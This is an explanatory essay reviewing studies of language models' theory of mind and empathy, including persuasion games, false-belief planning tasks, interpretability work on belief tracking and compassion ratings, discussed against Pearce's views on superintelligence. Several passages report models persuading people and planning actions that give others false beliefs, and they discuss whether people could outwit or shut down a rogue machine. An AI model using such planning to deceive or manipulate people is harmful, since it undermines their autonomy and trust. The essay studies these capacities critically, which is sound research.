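Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal from functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, or the beliefs and wishes behind it. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. They argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken because the tests measure only the literal kind. Measuring only that is usually enough when testing people, because a person who knows where Sally will look will normally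 use that knowledge, but we can't assume the same of a language model.

### A hundred rounds of rock

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time, such as rock. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who notices that the opponent always plays rock should play paper from then on and win almost every round.

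In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each model to predict the opponent's next move, and they used the accuracy of these predictions to measure literal theory of mind. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, which is the points the best reply to that particular opponent would have earned minus the points the player did earn, summed over all rounds. A player who moves at random averages zero points per round when the best reply would earn one, so its regret is 1 per round.

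Meta's LLaMA-2 70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves but had a regret of 0.97 per round, about the same as a player choosing at random. Playing the winning reply to each of its predictions would have reduced its regret to 0.05. The models Riemer and colleagues first tried tended to choose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. That is the textbook strategy against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it misses wins against an opponent that only plays rock.

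Predicting an opponent's next move is the easier step for a language model, since continuing a run of "rock, rock, rock" is close to the task its developers trained it on. Models sometimes failed to use the prediction, even when the researchers supplied it. LLaMA-3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when told what the opponent was about to play. A simple program that learned from a table of past results did better, with a regret of 0.08.

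A small version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason in writing before answering, had the opposite problem. Its regret was only 0.07, but it predicted just 64% of the moves. It also lost its skill when the opponent's moves depended on its own, and its regret rose to 0.91.

An opponent that always plays rock has no mind to read, as Riemer and colleagues accept. Their definition of functional theory of mind doesn't require a player to represent anybody's mental states. The game shows that a model can predict a move correctly and still not use the prediction, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act on their own, calls the "knowing-doing gap". The game is also a poor guide to newer models, since GPT-5 has done better than people at rock-paper-scissors against much less predictable programs.

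### Mary and the mouldy crisps

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) looked for the same gap in everyday situations. They had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories, kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers approved, and asked three questions about each. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it. Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier.

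1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? She is not. The story doesn't mention what she sees or believes, so the reader has to supply the fact that nobody can look through a closed can.
2. Will Mary pay for the crisps or report the mould? She will pay, because she doesn't know there is anything to report.
3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? It was, given what she knew.

Each answer follows from the one before. Every question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, adding GPT-5 in a later revision. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of these models.

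| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-4o almost always recognised that people like Mary were unaware of the problem, but still judged their actions unreasonable about 85% of the time. It seems to have judged them by what the story had told the reader. Strachan and colleagues had suggested that a model has less information to suppress than a child does, because it has no viewpoint of its own in the scene. These results suggest that a model still has a lot to suppress when the question doesn't mention what anyone knows.

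Some of the gap may come from the test's design. In every story the main character is unaware of the key fact and behaves reasonably, so a model that leaned towards negative answers would do well on the first question, about what she knows, and badly on the third, about whether her behaviour was reasonable. A Llama model with about a billion parameters scored 91.8% on the first question, higher than the reasoning model o1-mini, which gives reason to suspect this bias. The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous, because buying mouldy crisps is a sensible choice for Mary, who doesn't know about the mould, but still a bad outcome. Neither problem affects the question about what Mary will do, and most models did far worse on that question than on the one about what she knows.

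The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing the prompt. Telling models to consider everyone's mental state barely helped. Asking them to think step by step raised GPT-4o's score on behaviour from 49.5% to 62.8%, but slightly lowered Llama 3.1 405B's. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. After reasoning at some length, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, would keep away and call animal control, but its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

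Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question worked much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgment. Claude, at least, could infer what Mary knew and use that inference, but hadn't made it when it wasn't asked to.

### Choosing what to reveal

People also use their understanding of others to change what others think. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, built a game around this, MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals by deciding which facts to disclose. The persuader knows nine facts, which are the effects of each proposal on three things, and the target is missing four of them.

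Suppose the proposals concern AI policy. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target currently prefers C. The target dislikes fast AI development and likes public trust in AI. If the persuader discloses that A would slow development and C would speed it up, the target switches to A. But B would both slow development and increase public trust. If the persuader also discloses this, the target chooses B and the persuader loses.

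The target was a program that always chose the proposal that was best for it, given what it knew. It accepted whatever it was told, and the game prevented persuaders from lying. If the persuader asked what it knew or wanted, it answered truthfully, but it volunteered nothing. In half the games the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences from the start, and in the other half it had to ask about them.

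When players could see what the target was thinking, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in only 22%. When the target's thinking was hidden, people succeeded in 29% and o1-preview in about 18%, which was not reliably better than the 10% the researchers set as chance. People scored low partly because the game is hard to follow. Results among the 124 participants ranged from no wins to winning every game.

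The models mostly failed because they didn't ask what the target knew and wanted. People asked about all of it in about 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. Yet it could use the answers when it had them. When the researchers made it choose on each turn between disclosing a fact and asking a question, it won 80% of games, though they ran only 20 such games. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences did not help in the same way.

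Few listeners respond only to relevant facts, as the program does. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with OpenAI's later model o3 and then replaced the program with people. In one version, the researchers assigned the human targets a role and its preferences. In the other, the targets kept their own values. The table gives the percentage of games in which the persuader succeeded.

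| Target | Persuader | Mind hidden | Mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29 | 22 |
| Program | o3 | 6 | 65 |
| People playing a role | People | 34 | 35 |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51 | 66 |
| People with their own values | People | 37 | 54 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43 | 94 |

Like o1-preview, o3 failed against the program, but it persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did in every condition, and significantly better when it could see the target's preferences. It did so while asking very few questions. In the role-playing games where the target's mental state was hidden, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game and won half the games.

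Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades people without planning around their mental states. Their best evidence is that, in the role-playing games with hidden minds, the facts that o3 disclosed to human targets would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. But the figure for human persuaders was also 2%, so people weren't winning through carefully selected disclosures either, at least in those games. Human targets volunteered what they wanted, and they could go along with the persuader when they lost nothing by it, whereas the program kept its first choice in a tie.

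Given their assigned preferences, the human targets never ended up with a worse choice than the program would have made, and in 19% of the role-playing games they got a better one. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, and the researchers discarded more than half of the games with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the target's stated preferences.

### Arranging what others see

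In the Sally-Anne test, Anne gives Sally a false belief by moving a marble while Sally is out. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) puts the player in Anne's position. The player gets a list of beliefs to bring about and moves people and objects between rooms until the characters hold them. For example, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria, believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The player can take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception.

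Harder tasks combined up to three such goals or involved beliefs about beliefs. Slater and colleagues gave 600 tasks to six models and to 40 people. The people used a click-and-drag display and had first passed two practice tasks. For the models, the researchers also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what, so answering and acting can be compared on the same material. The percentages below cover the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. A model passed the question version only if it got every question right.

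| Player | Answers the questions | Brings the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| People | not tested | 55 |

The two older models, both from Anthropic's Claude Haiku line, almost never managed to create a false belief. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and Gemini show the gap that Riemer and colleagues described, but GPT-5 doesn't. It was the worst of the four at answering the questions and by far the best at acting, and a test made only of questions would have ranked these models almost backwards. GPT-5 completed 74 of the 102 tasks whose question versions it had failed.

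GPT-5 also beat the human participants, though the humans' success rate varied less between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. The characters in these tasks are very easy to manage because they go wherever the player sends them, don't consider the player's reasons, and believe only what they have seen.

### Matching words with a partner

A Schelling point is an option that stands out to everyone in a group, so they settle on it when they need to make the same choice but can't communicate. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used the idea to test whether models can allow for what a partner doesn't know. Two copies of a model each receive a profession, such as tailor and surgeon, and the same four words: bicycle, scalpel, fabric and stitches. They win if they pick the same word.

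The right choice depends on who knows whose profession. If each player knows the other's, both should pick "stitches", which fits both jobs. If the tailor knows the partner is a surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, the surgeon has only one profession to go on and should pick "scalpel", and the tailor should foresee this and pick it too. If neither knows the other's profession, Rocca and colleagues expect both to pick "bicycle", the only word unconnected with either job. The prompt tells each player exactly how much the other knows.

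Of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly better than the rest. It matched on the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations, but had trouble in the third unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the others, which were much smaller, matched only about 20–30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. The most common mistake was for the model playing the tailor to pick "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon knew about the tailor. In other games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly in their written reasoning but still failed to match.

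These results are preliminary. Each model played only ten games per combination of situation and prompt, always with a copy of itself, and no people took the test. "Bicycle" is also a debatable answer, because a surgeon who sees "fabric" on the list might guess that the partner is a tailor and try "stitches".

Even the strongest models did poorly on longer cooperative tasks. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of model-controlled agents in a simulated house, where each agent had private information, could enter only certain rooms and could send few messages. On the hard half of the 300 tasks, none of seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered 45% of questions about their partners' knowledge. Poor coordination, such as an agent not sharing a fact that its partner needed, caused 93% of the failures the researchers sampled.

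The zero is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the researchers generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that leading models had already failed. Google's Gemini Pro showed the reverse gap on the standard tasks, where it completed 39% of its attempts and answered 28% of the belief questions correctly. On the hard tasks, it completed 7% of its attempts and answered 63% of the questions correctly.

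### Pearce's forecast about human cunning

In 2012, Pearce expected people to outwit a rogue classical computer. At the time, no machine could follow a person's plans or persuade anyone in ordinary language.

Part of that expectation no longer holds. In short text conversations about policy, o3 changed strangers' choices at least as often as other people did. GPT-5 was more reliable than the people Slater and colleagues tested at planning a sequence of actions that would leave someone with a chosen false belief. It is no longer safe to assume that models can't plan a simple deception, though whether they would be inclined to deceive anyone is a separate question.

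Some of the other results fit Pearce's doubts rather well. Both o1-preview and o3 did badly when they had to find out what a reticent target knew and wanted, and models in the simulated house often withheld what their partners needed. Pearce was most sceptical about open-ended situations like these, which differ from a story followed by a question. But these failures are weak evidence of a permanent limit. Much stronger models have followed since OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the difference between GPT-5 and the Claude Haiku models shows how quickly scores on such tasks can change.

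None of these experiments tested the central claim, that people would outwit the machine. No participant was trying to trick a model or switch it off. Slater's characters obeyed every instruction, Rocca's players wanted the same outcome, and Moore's human targets had no reason to lie about their preferences and didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. A test would need people who knew they were facing a machine, could lie and confer, had days to plan and stood to gain from beating it. Success at MindGames is weak evidence of how a model would fare against such people.

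The persuasion results weaken the inference that a machine that reads minds poorly is safe. Pearce could fairly say that o3 relied on regularities, since it offered plenty of arguments and made little effort to learn about the particular person. But he took such reliance as a reason to expect that people would get the better of a machine. It severely handicapped o3 against the program, which required an exact understanding of its preferences, but not against people, because they told o3 what they wanted and were often willing to be persuaded.

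## How a model works out what someone believes

Pearce doubts that machines can read minds partly because he thinks people do it by consciously simulating one another's perspectives. If that were the only way to work out what somebody believes, a machine without conscious experience could not do it. Language models often answer theory-of-mind tests correctly, but their scores don't show how they reach the answers. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about how people work out what others believe, and researchers have more recently begun to examine what happens inside the models.

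### Simulation and theory

In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed a version of *simulation theory*, which holds that people understand others mainly by putting themselves in the other person's place. To predict a chess opponent's next move, for example, a player imagines having the opponent's position and goals, decides what to do, and expects the opponent to do the same. The player needs little general knowledge of how minds work, because their own mind works in much the same way as the opponent's.

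Simulation theorists disagree about whether working out someone's mental state requires introspection. In Alvin Goldman's account, when Lisa sees John grimace at a smell, she feels faint disgust herself, recognises it by introspection, and then judges that John is disgusted. Gordon thinks the introspection is unnecessary. To find out whether Tom believes that his dog enjoys television, Gordon would imagine being Tom, ask whether the dog enjoys television, and take the answer to be Tom's belief.

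The main rival is *theory-theory*, which holds that people rely on mostly unspoken rules about minds. For example, somebody who faces an object in good light will normally see it. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that children develop these rules much as scientists develop theories, by forming hypotheses and revising them when the evidence goes against them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) compares the two approaches to two ways an engineer could predict how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. The engineer can calculate it from aerodynamics or test a model of the plane. In simulation theory, one's own mind serves as the model. Most researchers now think people use both methods, though they disagree about how much each contributes.

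Theory-theory gives no reason to expect a system without experience to fail. Rules about who sees what can be put into words, so a machine could learn them from text. Language may help people learn them too, and Trott and colleagues cite studies linking children's language skills to their reasoning about minds. A machine that learned this way should make mistakes where it lacks a rule, and the models' errors about the transparent bag fit this.

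Simulation theory's predictions depend on which capacities the simulator has to reuse. Lisa reuses her capacity for disgust, which a machine that feels nothing lacks. The chess player mostly reuses an ability to choose moves, which a machine can have. Heal argued that it doesn't matter what carries out the process as long as similar mental states result, and *Think Twice* (2023) cites this argument to support a simulation-based method for language models. Pearce could reply that nothing in a digital computer is similar enough to a human mental state. That reply is stronger for disgust than for a belief about where a marble is.

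Simulation theorists also accept that simulation has limits. Daniel Dennett pointed out that someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind must rely on knowledge of bridges to work out what will happen. Heal and Goldman agreed about bridges, but replied that people are similar enough to simulate one another without a theory. Heal adds that predicting how a drug will affect someone's mind does take theory. So even if machines are too unlike people to simulate them, simulation theory does not imply that machines cannot understand people. To reach that conclusion, Pearce must also claim that no theory could ever be good enough.

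### Finding a barista's belief

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each word in a text and updates these lists in a series of layers. Components called attention heads do part of this updating by copying information from earlier words to later ones.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, searched this activity for beliefs. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement, such as "The pitcher contains oat milk," and recorded the activity of every attention head in Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each head, they trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on this activity. One predicted whether Noor would believe the statement, and the other predicted whether it was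 true.

Probes on many of the heads could predict whether the statement was true. On most heads, the probes for Noor's view did no better than guessing, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were right more than 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues call the information about what is true the model's own belief. That label goes further than the evidence, since the probe shows only that the model encodes the facts of the story.

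A probe can also pick up information that a model never uses. To check for this, the researchers pushed the model's activity in the direction that the probes associated with Noor believing a false statement. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on stories where the character was right fell from 95% to 85%. It answered both versions of a story correctly 58% of the time, up from 31%. Pushes in random directions had almost no effect.

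The result was weaker for a small DeepSeek model. Its false-belief score rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of cases where it got both versions right barely changed, from 37% to 38%. The push may mainly have made the model more likely to answer that people are mistaken, the same tendency that inflated GPT-3.5's early scores.

### Bob, Carla and the coffee

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model gets from a story to an answer about what a character believes, mainly in Meta's Llama-3-70B. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque, and neither person sees what the other does. Carla therefore believes the cup contains coffee, but the right answer to what Bob believes it contains is "unknown".

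When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model appears to proceed as follows:

1. It tags each item by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first container and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second.
2. It copies the tags for the character and the container to the drink that goes with them. The numbers for the word "coffee" now record that it is the second drink and belongs with the second character and the second container.
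3. When it reaches the question, it copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the last position in the text, where it will produce the answer.
4. It compares these tags with the ones stored at each drink. They match at "coffee", and the model retrieves the tag "second drink".
5. It uses that tag to find the word "coffee" and gives it as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a *lookback*. It is like finding a book in a library by looking up its shelf number in the catalogue and then going to that shelf.

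The researchers tested the last two steps with a second story, in which Carla and her cup come first and the cup contains tea. They copied the model's activity at the last position in the tea story into the same position while the model was processing the original story. When they copied activity from after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activity contained the answer itself. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, as tea is in the second, so the copied activity evidently contained the tag "first drink", which the model then used to look up a word in the original story.

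The model uses another lookback to track what the characters can see. Suppose the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he knows about the coffee. The model gives this sentence its own tag. While processing the question about Bob, it uses the tag to look back at the sentence and retrieve something about the person he observed. Prakash and colleagues think it retrieves Carla's tag, which would let it find the drink stored with Carla when it searches for Bob's beliefs. They are less sure of this step, because they can't rule out other possibilities with only two characters in the story.

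The researchers do have good evidence that the model makes this lookback. They copied the model's activity from a story where Bob could watch Carla into one where he couldn't. Copying it at the sentence about who sees whom could change the model's answer from "unknown" to "coffee" only up to layer 23, and copying it at the question did so only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only if they copied the activity at both places, as one would expect if the model was matching one against the other.

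This process seems more like looking up stored information than imagining oneself as Bob. It also uses a rule connecting seeing with believing, as theory-theory describes. However, the prompt included that rule: characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe. The experiment therefore shows how a model applies a small theory of mind, but not whether it would have supplied the theory itself. The story is also easier than the Sally-Anne test in one respect, because Bob never holds a false belief, though he may be ignorant. Prakash and colleagues did find that the mechanism carried over to the collection of stories that Noor comes from, which includes false beliefs.

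When the paper says the model "binds" Carla, the cup and the coffee together, it means that the model keeps track of which drink goes with which person and container. This is different from phenomenal binding, and the paper warns against treating its results as evidence of sentience. Pearce would agree with that warning, but he had argued that mind-reading depends on a unified conscious scene. In these very short stories, a system of tags was enough to work out what a character believed.

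### A shared store for beliefs and facts

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found something closer to simulation. They gave models short texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, and found a small part of the models' activity that holds the colour. Replacing it with the same part from a text about another colour changed the models' answers about Anna's belief and, almost as reliably, their answers about the real cup, so the models were using the same kind of store for both.

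A separate part of the model's activity, at the end of the question, determines which colour it gives. When Steele and colleagues copied this part from a question about somebody's belief, the model always switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never gave the colour from the text they had copied from. Removing this part from the model OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero.

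Some philosophers define simulation as reuse, in which a person represents someone else's mental state with a mechanism that normally produces the person's own mental states. The shared store fits that definition to some extent. It also resembles Gordon's suggestion that reporting Tom's beliefs is just reporting how things are in Tom's world. But a system that reasoned entirely from rules would also have to keep its conclusions somewhere, and it could use the same store, so the shared store doesn't show that a model is simulating. A model that reached Anna's conclusions by running its own reasoning on what she knows would be better evidence of simulation.

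Simulation theorists also cite egocentric errors, in which people attribute their own knowledge to others. Models make similar errors. For example, GPT-4o judged Mary by what the reader knew about the mouldy crisps. When a question didn't specify whose view it was about, the models that Steele and colleagues studied usually gave the real colour. These results fit a system that simulates other people but has trouble setting aside its own information. They also fit a system whose rules about other people are incomplete.

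These experiments used simple texts and mostly small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* finds only limited evidence that models and people work alike internally, and adds that researchers haven't settled how people work out what others believe.

### Leaving the room

Goldman's version of simulation theory holds that people attribute mental states to others by first recognising those states in themselves. This implies that nobody who is good at reading other minds should be bad at reading their own.

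In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) found what looks like that combination in language models. Ackerman had 28 models and ten people play a game about objects hidden in containers. The player has a teammate and two opponents, who come and go while objects are moved. At the end, one character has to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before that, the player can give up half a point to tell someone what a container holds or to ask someone, or can pass without losing anything.

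Suppose a teammate leaves the room and somebody then swaps the ball in the bag for a banana. If the teammate has to name the contents, the player should tell them about the banana. Now suppose the player puts a stapler in the bag and leaves while others, including a teammate, stay behind. Under the rules, players don't hear about changes made while they are out, so if the player has to name the contents, they should ask the teammate who stayed.

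When models had to choose immediately, the best recent ones did about as well as people at judging what a teammate knew. No model did much better than chance at recognising its own possible ignorance, whereas people found this about as easy as the other tasks. Ackerman then retested some of the more successful models in two other ways. In one, they answered direct questions about who knew what, and in the other, they chose an action after reading a list of what each player knew. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

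| Whose knowledge | Choosing an action | Answering a question | Choosing with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own | 53 | 62 | 92 |
| The teammate's | 89 | 95 | 98 |

The models could evidently follow the rules and act on information about their own ignorance once they had it, but they had trouble inferring it. They also did better when they wrote out their reasoning first, and several recent models then matched people on this task. Ackerman notes that children develop a comparable awareness of their own ignorance only after age five.

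The results are some evidence against the view that these models read minds in Goldman's way, but the two tasks also differ in what the text tells the model. The text describes the swap that the teammate missed, so the model can compare what happened with what the teammate saw. When the player leaves, the text describes no swap, and the model has to infer that one might have happened. A fairer comparison would include a teammate who might have missed something that the text doesn't mention. Also, although the text calls the player "you", the player is a character, so a model could fail this task and still be able to report on its own internal states.

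Gordon's version of simulation theory might predict the mistake. On his account, people find out what they believe about a bag's contents by asking what is in the bag. The model last read that the bag contained a stapler, so it already has an answer and nothing prompts it to ask anyone. Poor self-modelling is therefore weak evidence against simulation that depends on introspection, and it is not evidence against simulation in general.

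### Worley's objection

The difference between simulation and theory also matters for Pearce's claim about motives. He argues that a mind which represented others' feelings adequately would care about them. The argument appears in the 2012 chapter, which the blog Qualia Computing excerpts under the title *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*

In a comment dated 25 August 2019, G Gordon Worley III, who writes about AI safety, objected that Pearce's argument assumes a superintelligence would understand others as humans do. Worley thought humans model other people by reusing the machinery they use to model themselves. If a superintelligence didn't do the same, Worley saw no reason to expect it to have empathy, and thought the argument would fail.

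Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, who runs the blog, replied the same day. He distinguished causal power from full-spectrum intelligence and granted that a zombie AI could "take over the world". But he said it could not explore kinds of experience that evolution has never used, and would not be full-spectrum in Pearce's sense. He added that a full-spectrum mind would see through the ordinary belief that each person is a separate, lasting self and, if it was rational, would therefore aim at the wellbeing of all sentient beings. He said this was no reason to stop worrying about AI without experience.

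The reply preserves Pearce's definition but allows that a machine without empathy could decide the future, which is much of what makes Worley's objection important. It also doesn't explain why a conscious mind would have to reuse its own machinery. Such a mind might represent someone's agony in full detail but keep that representation separate from whatever governs its choices. Gómez-Emilsson tries to close this gap with his remark about selves, but the remark relies on a view about personal identity and rationality rather than on the accuracy of the representation.

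The work on lookbacks gives Worley some support, because it describes a system that tracks Bob's beliefs by matching tags, with no sign that it uses anything like a self. The models Steele and colleagues studied do reuse a shared store, but it holds facts about the world, and storing two colours in the same way gives no reason to expect empathy. But Worley's objection is about feelings, and these experiments dealt only with beliefs about drinks and cups. A model could use tags for beliefs and something quite different for pain. Researchers can also train a model to represent itself and others more similarly, which suggests that the overlap Worley had in mind could depend on how developers build a system as well as on how intelligent it is.

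## Understanding feelings one has never had

Pearce's claim is about empathy, and the feeling he cares most about is pain. A machine might perfectly track who saw the marble move in a false-belief test without understanding how bad a toothache is, or knowing what to write to someone whose father has just died.

### Three things people call empathy

People use "empathy" for at least three things, which often occur together. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another being thinks or feels. *Affective empathy* is feeling something similar to what another being feels because that being feels it. *Empathic concern* is responding to another being's situation by wanting that being to fare well.

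Suppose a plane hits turbulence and Maya, who is afraid of flying, grips her armrest. The man on her left judges that she is too frightened to notice anything else, and he steals her purse. He has only cognitive empathy. A toddler across the aisle sees Maya's face, becomes frightened too and starts to cry. That is affective empathy, though the toddler doesn't know what Maya is afraid of and isn't trying to help her. Maya's husband has empathic concern. He is calm and mistakes her fear for airsickness, but he wants her to feel better, so he asks for some ginger ale.

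False-belief tasks test only part of cognitive empathy, whereas Pearce models a full-spectrum mind on mirror-touch synaesthesia, which is close to an extreme form of affective empathy. He is right that something with no experience cannot have affective empathy, because affective empathy is by definition feeling something. It is less clear whether something with no experience can have cognitive empathy for feelings, and experiments can help answer that question.

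Even cognitive empathy for feelings covers several abilities, including predicting what people will say about a feeling, responding suitably to it, and knowing what it is like to have it. Nearly all the evidence about language models concerns prediction and response.

### Choosing the right emotion

Psychologists measure knowledge about feelings with tests of emotional intelligence. In one question, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The best answer is relief.

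In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five tests of this sort to six models, including ChatGPT-4, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists first validated them. The last column below shows the average score from guessing.

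| What the test-taker has to do | Models | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the emotion in a short story | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| Name a blend of two emotions | 85 | 67 | 20 |
| Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 78 | 52 | 25 |
| Choose thoughts to have when upset at work | 86 | 56 | 50 |
| Choose how to deal with an upset colleague or client | 75 | 45 | 20 |

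The gap is largest, at 30 points, on the two workplace tests at the bottom, but these probably exaggerate the models' lead. People had to say what they would think or do, whereas the models were told to choose the correct option. A person who knows that brooding is unhelpful, but broods anyway and admits it, loses marks. People scored barely above chance on the test about thoughts, which is hard to explain if the test measures only knowledge. The other three tests, where the models lead by 18 to 26 points, offer a fairer comparison.

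The people in the original samples may also have been rather weak at these tests. Schlegel and colleagues gave the same tests, two of them shortened, to 467 new people, who averaged 62%, still well below the models' average.

The answer keys come from experts or psychological theories, so a high score means agreeing with psychologists about what people typically feel and what helps them. The models have presumably read a lot of psychology, and they may have read some of the test questions, since the full lists for three of the tests are online.

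To test whether ChatGPT-4 could do more than recognise old questions, Schlegel and colleagues had it write new versions of all five tests, with answer keys. People found the new versions about as hard as the originals overall, and those who did well on an original tended to do well on its replacement (the correlation was 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Other people compared the new scenarios with the old ones and found no close match for 88% of them, so ChatGPT-4 had not just paraphrased the questions it had seen.

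The new tests varied in quality, though. ChatGPT-4's version of the test about effective actions was much too easy, since people scored 93% on it, compared with 69% on the original. In the new version of the test about naming an emotion, how well a person did on one question barely predicted how they would do on the others.

These results are about predicting feelings from situations, and Schlegel and colleagues claim only that the models have cognitive empathy. People can state much of this knowledge as rules. For example, people tend to feel relieved when something unpleasant ends. Applying that rule to Alfonso doesn't require ever having felt relieved.

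### Replies to people in distress

Knowing that someone feels sad is different from finding something good to say to them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared written replies from GPT-4 and from people to ten short accounts of personal experiences, half happy and half unhappy. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each account. To get the human replies, the researchers asked ten people to write replies and chose the five people whose replies their colleagues ranked as most compassionate. In later experiments, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis helpline wrote the human replies.

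Across four experiments, 556 people read the replies in pairs and rated how compassionate each one was from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the selected writers 3.50. In the comparison with the helpline volunteers, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the volunteers 3.47. GPT-4's lead was larger when the experience was unhappy.

GPT-4's lead was smaller among readers who knew which replies came from AI, falling from 0.83 to 0.38 points in the experiment with the helpline volunteers.

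The comparison with trained volunteers is less impressive than it sounds. The volunteers normally help people by telephone, where they can ask questions and hear the caller's voice, but here they had to write a single message about somebody else's story. They did no better than the writers without training. There were only five volunteers, and onlookers, rather than the people in distress, judged the replies.

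*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, covers eight studies that measured empathy. With one exception, readers generally found the models' replies at least as empathetic as doctors' replies. In the best-known study, clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to questions on a medical forum to be empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors' answers. But busy doctors on a forum may not be trying hard to sound warm.

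Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose whether a human or an AI would reply to them. In one scenario, you arrive at your parents' house to tell your father how much you care about him and find that he has died in his sleep. Participants imagined themselves in the situation, picked a card from either a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI", and read a reply that actually came from that source.

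In the first experiment, participants chose the human deck 57% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the AI had put in more effort. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. In a later experiment, Wenger and colleagues used the human replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected. The AI's lead in empathy ratings fell to 0.18 points, and participants chose the human deck 62% of the time. The size of the AI's lead evidently depends a great deal on who writes the human replies.

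How empathetic readers find a reply also depends on who they think wrote it. Wenger and colleagues describe an experiment in which every participant received a reply written by AI, randomly labelled as coming from a person or from AI. Participants found the reply more empathetic when it was labelled as coming from a person. The more they suspected that this person had used AI to edit the reply, the less empathetic they found it.

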